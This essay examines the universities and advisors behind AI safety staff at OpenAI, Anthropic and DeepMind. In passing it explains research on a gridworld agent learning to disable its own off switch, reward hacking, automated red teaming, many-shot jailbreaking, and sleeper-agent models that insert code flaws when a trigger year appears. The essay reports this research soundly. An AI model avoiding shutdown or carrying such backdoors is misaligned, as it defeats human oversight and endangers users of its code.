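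An author list this long probably also includes people who didn't have safety roles. Clark, for instance, had worked on strategy and communications at OpenAI. Counting everyone as safety staff is much easier to defend for a young company whose paper described alignment as one of its "primary, ongoing goals" than for a large company's report on a new model.

OpenAI's 2023 list is closer to a real team, but the doctoral backgrounds of nine of its ten primary authors are unknown. If one of them, Yining Chen, is the Stanford researcher of the same name and was a doctoral student there, the minimum share of Berkeley and Stanford alumni would rise from 8% to 17%.

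As few as 14 more checks could narrow these ranges enough to show that doctoral alumni were a minority on all three lists. That requires confirming that more than half of the people on each list were not doctoral students at Berkeley or Stanford. The count already has six such people for Anthropic and needs six more. It needs three more for DeepMind and five more for OpenAI's 2023 list.

Judging by the last column of the table, the share was probably lower in the later groups than in OpenAI's first one. Even if half of the authors whose status is unknown turned out to be alumni, which seems generous, the share would be only 41% at Anthropic in 2021 and 46% at OpenAI in 2023.

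### Ideas travelled further than people

A count of people doesn't measure the influence of their papers. *AI Safety Gridworlds* may have had no authors from Berkeley or Stanford, but four of its eight test problems match problems in *Concrete Problems*: side effects, reward hacking (which the DeepMind team called reward gaming), safe exploration, and situations unlike those in training.

A gridworld is a very simple computer game. A machine moves around a board of at most 10 by 10 cells, one cell at a time. In most of these games it loses a point for every step and gets 50 for reaching a goal. The unusual part was a second score, which the machine never sees. The visible reward *R* is what it learns from, while the hidden performance score *R** measures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues used this to divide safety problems into two groups:

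- robustness problems, where *R* and *R** are the same, but the machine has to cope with changed surroundings, hostile opponents or dangerous experiments;
- specification problems, where *R* and *R** differ, because the designers left something out of the reward.

In one specification problem, the direct route to the goal goes through a cell where the machine has a 50% chance of being switched off for the rest of the episode. It can prevent this by taking a longer route over a button. Suppose the direct route takes 7 steps and the detour takes 13. An uninterrupted machine on the direct route scores 50 − 7 = 43, but an interrupted one loses a point for each of the episode's 100 steps. The two strategies are worth:

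- direct route: 0.5 × 43 + 0.5 × (−100) = −28.5;
- detour over the button: 50 − 13 = 37.

A machine that learns only from the reward can be expected to disable its own off switch. The hidden score counts only uninterrupted episodes, in which the direct route scores 43 and the detour 37. The designers admitted that this defines safe behaviour imperfectly, since a machine that knew in advance whether it would be interrupted could exploit it.

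In another game, a box blocks the machine's path. The machine can push it into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route that leaves it movable. The visible reward is higher for the short route. The hidden score subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for one against a wall.

The team tried two standard learning algorithms. With some tuning, both earned the visible reward well. They scored badly on the hidden measure in the specification problems, as expected, since neither could detect it. The result is more useful as a minimum standard, because a method that can't keep a machine from trapping a box on a tiny board is unlikely to work in a factory.

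The team's list of possible remedies for the off-switch problem included keeping the machine uncertain about its reward, the idea from CHAI's off-switch game. DeepMind's researchers could use that idea without hiring anyone from Berkeley, and they also brought ideas of their own. Laurent Orseau, one of the eight, had co-written a 2016 paper on machines that neither seek nor avoid interruption, the problem on which the off-switch game above is based.

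The DeepMind team left out oversight, the remaining problem from *Concrete Problems*, because it was too hard to turn into a gridworld. Christiano and Irving complemented this work at OpenAI by studying oversight through amplification and debate. Leike, who led the gridworlds paper, later ran alignment research at OpenAI. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the gridworlds, which were written for earlier algorithms, to test language model agents.

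### The advisors behind the names

Five of the seven confirmed doctoral alumni on the early rosters have a known advisor, and no professor advised more than one of them. Umesh Vazirani advised Christiano, Pieter Abbeel advised Schulman, Percy Liang advised Steinhardt, and Ron Fedkiw advised Irving. Steinhardt and Dan Klein co-advised Burns. The six professors' fields range from quantum computing to film effects.

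Schulman, Steinhardt and Burns are all academic descendants of Michael Jordan, a Berkeley statistician and computer scientist. Jordan and Klein co-advised Liang, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry for Liang. Liang then advised Steinhardt, who co-advised Burns. Schulman's link is through Abbeel, whose advisor, Andrew Ng, was Jordan's student. This shared lineage reflects Jordan's importance to machine learning more than anything about safety, because he has trained so many people that a random group of American AI researchers would probably include some of his descendants too.

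The result is different for a larger set, the 18 doctoral alumni who have or had a confirmed safety role at one of the three labs in any year up to 2026. All of them except Henighan have a known advisor, which leaves 17. In the table, a student with several known advisors counts as a fraction of a student for each advisor.

| Professor | University | Students in safety roles | Split credit |
|---|---|---|---|
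| Stuart Russell | Berkeley | Shah, Toyer, Jenner, Carroll, Emmons | 3.8 |
| Pieter Abbeel | Berkeley | Schulman, Achiam, Shah | 2.3 |
| Noah Goodman | Stanford | Ouyang, Mu | 2 |
| Dan Klein | Berkeley | Burns, Zhong, Wallace | 1.5 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Berkeley | Burns, Zhong | 1 |
| Umesh Vazirani | Berkeley | Christiano | 1 |
| David Wagner | Berkeley | Carlini | 1 |
| Hillel Adesnik | Berkeley | Mossing | 1 |
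| Ron Fedkiw | Stanford | Irving | 1 |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | Shah, Carroll | 0.8 |
| Dawn Song | Berkeley | Wallace | 0.5 |
| Christopher Potts | Stanford | Bowman | 0.5 |
| Christopher Manning | Stanford | Bowman | 0.5 |

Russell has the most credit by a clear margin, and he and Abbeel together have 36% of the total. Nine of the 13 professors are credited with one student or less. The safety staff from these universities therefore came partly from one specialised group and partly from various labs that mostly worked on other things.

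Russell's lead is probably somewhat exaggerated. His students are easier to find because CHAI publishes a list of its students, while many other groups don't. The table also doesn't include everyone on the labs' staff, so it can't be used to calculate the share who came through Berkeley and Stanford.

Counting students from a database would give a worse estimate. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's page for Pieter Abbeel lists 11 students, including Schulman and Achiam, but not Chelsea Finn or Jonathan Ho. Its page for Liang lists only two, Steinhardt and Daniel Selsam, and omits Sang Michael Xie, who went to OpenAI. A count based on these pages would mostly measure which students had sent in their details.

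The advisors' own jobs don't explain the early placements either. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Abbeel was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017. His position could have helped Achiam get his internship, but Schulman was there before Abbeel. Vazirani and Fedkiw have no known role at any of the labs.

### Has the share changed since 2023?

The six rosters end in December 2023, and no list from 2025 or 2026 has enough confirmed degrees to add a recent row for any of the labs. The advisor table shows that Berkeley and Stanford alumni kept joining the teams, but not whether their share rose or fell, because the teams were also hiring from elsewhere.

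Berkeley and Stanford are very unlikely to still supply close to three quarters of the safety staff, because the teams are now too large. Three quarters of the 373 people in Glass.ai's 2026 estimate would be about 280, and only two of the alumni on CHAI's list had confirmed safety roles at the three labs. To reach 280, the two universities would have needed many more groups sending nearly all their students into safety work.

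The alumni share of a team can fall even as the number of alumni grows. If a team of four had three alumni and a later team of 100 has 20, the share drops from 75% to 20% while the number of alumni rises almost sevenfold. Students at the two universities would then find it easier than before to get such a job, even though alumni would make up a much smaller part of the field.

It would be fairer to draw the new roster from each lab's first system card of the year, counting everyone credited with safety work, than from a paper already known to include an alumnus. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical safety is the obvious candidate for that lab, but its first author is Shah, a Berkeley alumnus. Anthropic's report on testing OpenAI's models has the same problem because it includes Sam Bowman, a Stanford alumnus. If a system card doesn't separate safety staff from everyone else, the lab's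 next card that does could replace it.

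## How do other universities compare?

Jan Leike and Tom Everitt, two of the eight DeepMind researchers who wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds*, took their doctorates under Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. Hutter had earlier supervised Shane Legg, a DeepMind cofounder who also co-wrote the paper, in Switzerland. This connection apparently helped Leike and Everitt join DeepMind.

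### Hutter's students

Hutter's best-known work is AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfectly intelligent machine. He and Legg proposed scoring any policy π by how well it does across all possible environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest such program, and V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ. Simpler environments count for more, so one with a 10-bit program has eight times the weight of one with a 13-bit program. AIXI is the machine with the highest possible score. Nobody can build it, because no program can calculate K for every environment, but theorists can still prove things about it.

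Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. In a badly chosen language, one of the shortest programs might describe a world that punishes AIXI forever if it takes any action but one. AIXI would stick to that action and never discover that the real world is different.

Everitt worked on reward hacking. In 2017 he, Hutter, Legg and two DeepMind colleagues, Victoria Krakovna and Laurent Orseau, analysed machines whose reward readings are wrong in some situations. Choosing the situation with the highest reading is dangerous because that reading may come from a broken sensor. One remedy they studied is to choose at random among many situations with good readings. Suppose 5 situations out of 1,000 have a broken sensor that always shows the maximum, which no working sensor reaches. A machine that maximises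 the reading will always end up in one of those five. A machine that picks at random from the 100 situations with the best readings will do so only 5% of the time, though it gives up some genuine reward.

Legg's doctorate is from Lugano, Krakovna's is in statistics from Harvard, and Pedro Ortega, another of the eight, has one from Cambridge. With these three, at least five of the eight have doctorates from universities other than Berkeley and Stanford. This lowers the highest possible share of Berkeley and Stanford doctoral alumni in DeepMind's 2017 group from 75% to 38%.

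### Oxford, New York, Toronto and elsewhere

Sebastian Farquhar joined Google DeepMind's safety team after an Oxford doctorate on uncertainty in neural networks. He was first author of the company's 2023 critique of Collin Burns's contrast-consistent search. Samuel Albanie, who co-wrote the company's 2025 safety plan, also has an Oxford doctorate. University College London matters mostly because of DeepMind's founders. Demis Hassabis earned his doctorate there and met Legg, then a postdoc.

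Ethan Perez did his doctorate at New York University on finding and fixing harmful behaviour in language models. As a student he worked at DeepMind with Geoffrey Irving, Mia Glaese and others on automated red teaming, in which one language model writes questions meant to provoke offensive replies from another. They found tens of thousands of such replies, far more than a few human testers could have collected. Perez then joined Anthropic, as did Sam Bowman, who had been a professor at NYU and has a doctorate from Stanford.

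Toronto's influence on AI safety teams is less clear than its influence on AI as a whole. Observer's *The University of Toronto’s Alumni Are Everywhere in the A.I. Boom* (2026) credits the university with more than 86 AI start-ups and with people behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and xAI. Ilya Sutskever, who took his doctorate there under Geoffrey Hinton, co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team. Cem Anil, a Toronto doctoral student, was first author of Anthropic's paper on many-shot jailbreaking. Observer also includes Andrej Karpathy, who would not count as a Toronto doctoral graduate in safety because his doctorate is from Stanford, his Toronto degree is a bachelor's, and he now runs pretraining at Anthropic.

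| Doctorate from | Person | Doctoral research | Safety work at a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANU | Jan Leike | Theory of reinforcement learning | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| ANU | Tom Everitt | Safety of general AI | DeepMind |
| Oxford | Sebastian Farquhar | Uncertainty in neural networks | Google DeepMind |
| Cambridge | Pedro Ortega | Decisions with limited resources | DeepMind |
| NYU | Ethan Perez | Harmful behaviour in language models | Anthropic |
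| Harvard | Victoria Krakovna | Interpretable statistical models | DeepMind |
| Harvard | Trenton Bricken | Sparse representations | Anthropic |
| MIT | Wes Gurnee | Interpretability | Anthropic |
| Toronto | Ilya Sutskever | Recurrent neural networks | OpenAI |
| Princeton | Dario Amodei | Nerve cells in the retina | OpenAI |
| Carnegie Mellon | Anca Dragan | Robot motion | Google DeepMind |

The people in this table are examples, so the number of rows for each university doesn't measure how many safety researchers it has produced. The examples show that a safety researcher could come from almost any strong technical programme. Only about half of the people listed did their doctorate on a subject close to their later safety work.

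### People without a doctorate

Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He has a mathematics degree from Cambridge and no PhD. He worked briefly at Anthropic with Chris Olah, who has no degree, and then did some of his best-known research independently.

Nanda trained a small network to add two numbers, *a* and *b*, and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The network first memorised its training examples and only much later learned to handle new ones. By examining its weights, he and his co-authors found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. With w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, it calculated

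cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

and the matching formula for the sine. It then chose the answer *c* that made cos(w(a + b − c)) largest, combining several values of k. The cosine peaks when *c* is the correct remainder, because going all the way round a circle brings you back to the start. Nobody had taught the network any trigonometry.

Nanda's co-authors included Jacob Steinhardt and Lawrence Chan of Berkeley, so a count of a university's alumni can leave out researchers who benefited from its expertise.

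Evan Hubinger has a bachelor's degree from Harvey Mudd College. He is not a Berkeley alumnus, but he worked in the city at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, before joining Anthropic. In 2024 he and his colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

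OpenAI has hired researchers just out of high school, according to the *AI Talent Report* by the White House Council of Economic Advisers. A comparison limited to doctorates would leave them out.

### Where AI graduates go

In *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, Fry and Glennon (2025) studied a much larger group. Georgetown University researchers had collected career data on 1,757 people who finished PhDs between 2014 and 2018 at 20 highly ranked American universities. They identified AI dissertations by searching for phrases such as "autonomous vehicles" and "random forest", a standard machine learning technique. Fry and Glennon added the publications of 1,408 advisors, surveyed students and advisors, and interviewed five people. Only 14% of the students and 10% of the advisors who received the survey completed it.

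About 58% of the graduates took a first job in industry, and 36% went to one of 22 companies that the study classed as top employers. Google hired the most, 127, followed by Facebook with 66, Microsoft with 55 and Stanford University with 45. The 22 companies include Disney and Wells Fargo but not OpenAI, which was still small, or Anthropic, which didn't exist when the Georgetown team gathered its data in 2020. The study therefore describes graduates' moves to large technology companies shortly before the labs' safety teams grew.

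Much of the analysis compares students who took their first degree in the United States with those who took it abroad. Students from poorer Asian countries, nearly all from India and China, were about 22 percentage points more likely than American-educated students to do an industry internship. This comparison controls for university, department, graduation year, earlier publications and earlier industry jobs. They were also 18 points more likely to start their careers at a top employer. That gap fell to 8 points when Fry and Glennon compared students with the same internship experience, which suggests that internships played an important part in getting those jobs. But companies presumably offer internships to students they already want to hire, so this isn't proof.

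The study measured an advisor's industry ties by counting the papers the advisor had written with company researchers in the five years before the student arrived. Students whose advisors had more of these papers were more likely to do internships, and the link was strongest for students from the poorer Asian countries. In the survey, 27% of those students said an advisor had directly helped them get an internship, compared with 5% of American-educated students.

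Advisors' ties mattered less in the best computer science departments, where companies recruit through formal partnerships. If the same is true of safety jobs, a well-connected professor would make less difference at Berkeley or Stanford than at a university where the labs rarely recruit. Hutter's students fit this idea, although the study didn't include ANU. But safety teams are small and specialised, so they may rely on personal recommendations more than Google does.

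The main table gives separate counts of graduates by university and by employer, so it can't show whether Berkeley sent a larger share of its students to Google than MIT did. It also doesn't distinguish safety jobs from other research jobs.

### Rankings of OpenAI's staff

Several company-wide rankings put Stanford first among the universities that OpenAI's employees attended. Mortensen (2024), on a software company's blog, gave numbers:

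| University | OpenAI employees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 192 | 13.0% |
| Berkeley | 167 | 11.3% |
| MIT | 107 | 7.2% |
| Carnegie Mellon | 89 | 6.0% |
| Harvard | 71 | 4.8% |
| Oxford | 40 | 2.7% |
| Princeton | 34 | 2.3% |

These percentages imply a total of about 1,480 people, but Mortensen's breakdown of staff by type of work implies about 3,500. The ranking therefore probably leaves out more than half of the people in his data. He put 106 people in "Community and Social Services", which is surprisingly many for an AI company. The job categories look like LinkedIn's, so the numbers probably come from what people wrote on their profiles, or from software that tried to classify it.

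In *OpenAI talent pipelines flow from universities*, Sánchez Baquedano (2025) relied on figures that another writer had obtained from Harmonic, a company that sells data on start-ups. He wrote that most of OpenAI's talent pipeline started at Stanford and the University of California, but he gave no numbers and didn't specify which of the University of California's ten campuses he meant. In Mortensen's table, Stanford, Berkeley and UCLA together account for only 28.5%. Oxford is tenth in Mortensen's list, but the top ten that Sánchez Baquedano described ten months later included only American universities.

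Neither ranking is much use for studying safety teams, because both cover salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers, and both count a Stanford bachelor's degree the same as a Stanford PhD. If safety staff made up 3% of the 1,480 people, the share Glass.ai later estimated for four labs combined, there would be about 44 of them, and the 192 Stanford alumni could include all of them or none.

### Working out the ratios

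One of the two numbers in a representation ratio, the university's share of all doctorates in the relevant fields, is available for the United States. In 2024, American universities awarded 2,595 doctorates in computer and information sciences, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Top 20 doctorate-granting institutions ranked by total number of research doctorate recipients*. Stanford awarded 55 of them and Berkeley 44, together 3.8% of the total.

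Figures for how many people on each safety team have a doctorate, and from where, are missing except for OpenAI's early group of four paper authors. All four have doctorates, three of them from Berkeley or Stanford. For Anthropic's 22 authors in 2021, only a minimum share from the two universities can be calculated. It is two in 22, assuming that all 22 had doctorates and that only the two confirmed Stanford graduates came from either university.

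| Comparison group | Berkeley and Stanford | All | Share | Ratio, OpenAI 2016–18 | Minimum ratio, Anthropic 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, 2022 | 90 | 2,188 | 4.1% | 18 | 2.2 |
| Computer science, 2024 | 99 | 2,595 | 3.8% | 20 | 2.4 |
| Computer science, mathematics and statistics, 2024 | 167 | 4,599 | 3.6% | 21 | 2.5 |
| The same plus physical sciences, 2024 | 358 | 9,966 | 3.6% | 21 | 2.5 |
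| AI dissertations at 20 top universities, 2014–18 | 347 | 1,757 | 19.7% | 3.8 | 0.5 |

Adding mathematics or physics hardly changes the result, because Berkeley and Stanford award a similar share of doctorates in each group. Counting only AI dissertations changes it a lot. The ratios in the last row are probably too low, because that row leaves out every American university beyond the 20. The ratios in the other rows are probably too high, because most computer science doctorates have nothing to do with AI. A fair ratio for OpenAI's first group is likely between 4 and 20.

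Even this wide range depends on four people. With the 2024 computer science counts, Berkeley on its own has a ratio of 29 because of Paul Christiano and John Schulman, and Stanford has a ratio of 12 because of Irving. Princeton awarded 35 of the doctorates, so Amodei alone gives it a ratio of 19. This is higher than Stanford's ratio, but it is not good evidence that Princeton was a better source of safety researchers.

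The official counts also have problems. In the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics tables, MIT's computer science doctorates appear to have doubled, from 42 in 2022 to 85 in 2024. But its doctorates in "multidisciplinary" sciences fell from 119 to 46 over the same period, so much of the increase may come from a change in how people classified their degrees.

The Council of Economic Advisers, using a different federal database, counted only 1,484 PhDs in "computer science" in 2022, and 205 labelled "artificial intelligence". Many AI students graduate from other departments. In Fry and Glennon's sample, 782 came from engineering departments and 406 from computer science.

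The years covered by the data don't match the alumni's careers either. Irving graduated in 2007 and Christiano in 2017. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Universities That Granted the Most Research Doctorates Over All and by Field* covers 2016–17, which is closer to the time of the early hires. Stanford led in mathematics and computer sciences that year with 84 doctorates, and Berkeley tied for fourth with 61. By 2022 Berkeley was slightly ahead in the same fields, 87 to 79, so their relative sizes can change noticeably within a few years.

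### Why did the labs hire from different places?

Distance is the simplest explanation. OpenAI's San Francisco office is close to Berkeley and Stanford, and three of its four early safety authors had been doctoral students at one of them. DeepMind was in London, and no one in its 2017 group is confirmed to have studied at either university.

Distance may explain why DeepMind's group included few Californian graduates, but if it were the main reason, British universities should have supplied most of the group. Of the five authors whose doctorates are known, only Ortega had a British one. Two of the others earned theirs in Canberra, one in Lugano and one at Harvard.

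Later moves are also evidence against distance as an explanation. Of the five CHAI students with confirmed safety roles, three went to Google DeepMind. This would be strong evidence if all three had moved to London, but Google DeepMind also has staff in California. The 2017 group is a better test because it predates the merger with Google Brain, although it has only eight people.

The size of a university's programme explains even less. In 2024 the University of Illinois awarded 80 computer science doctorates and Carnegie Mellon 77, compared with Berkeley's 44, yet neither is as well known for producing safety researchers. MIT had 174 graduates in the AI dissertation sample, 20 more than Berkeley. The sample includes only 53 from Carnegie Mellon, which is suspiciously low for a university that awards over 70 computer science doctorates a year. The search probably missed many of its dissertations,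 so a ratio based on that figure would be unreliable.

Research topics explain the individual cases better. DeepMind's founders wanted to build general intelligence, and Hutter's students had spent years proving theorems about it. OpenAI's early work relied on reinforcement learning, which Berkeley taught unusually well. When language models became the main product, people who had studied how to test them, such as Perez and Bowman, became more valuable to Anthropic. But this explanation is easy to construct afterwards, and someone could probably have explained a different set of hires just as convincingly.

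Money for safety students may have helped too. Open Philanthropy gave CHAI about $5.6 million when the center opened in 2016, a sum no ordinary research group could expect for work on safety. But the foundation also paid for students elsewhere. Of the seven doctoral students who became its first AI fellows in 2018, only two were at Berkeley or Stanford. The effect of the CHAI grant is also hard to separate from that of Stuart Russell, the professor who won it, because he would have attracted some safety students to Berkeley without the money.
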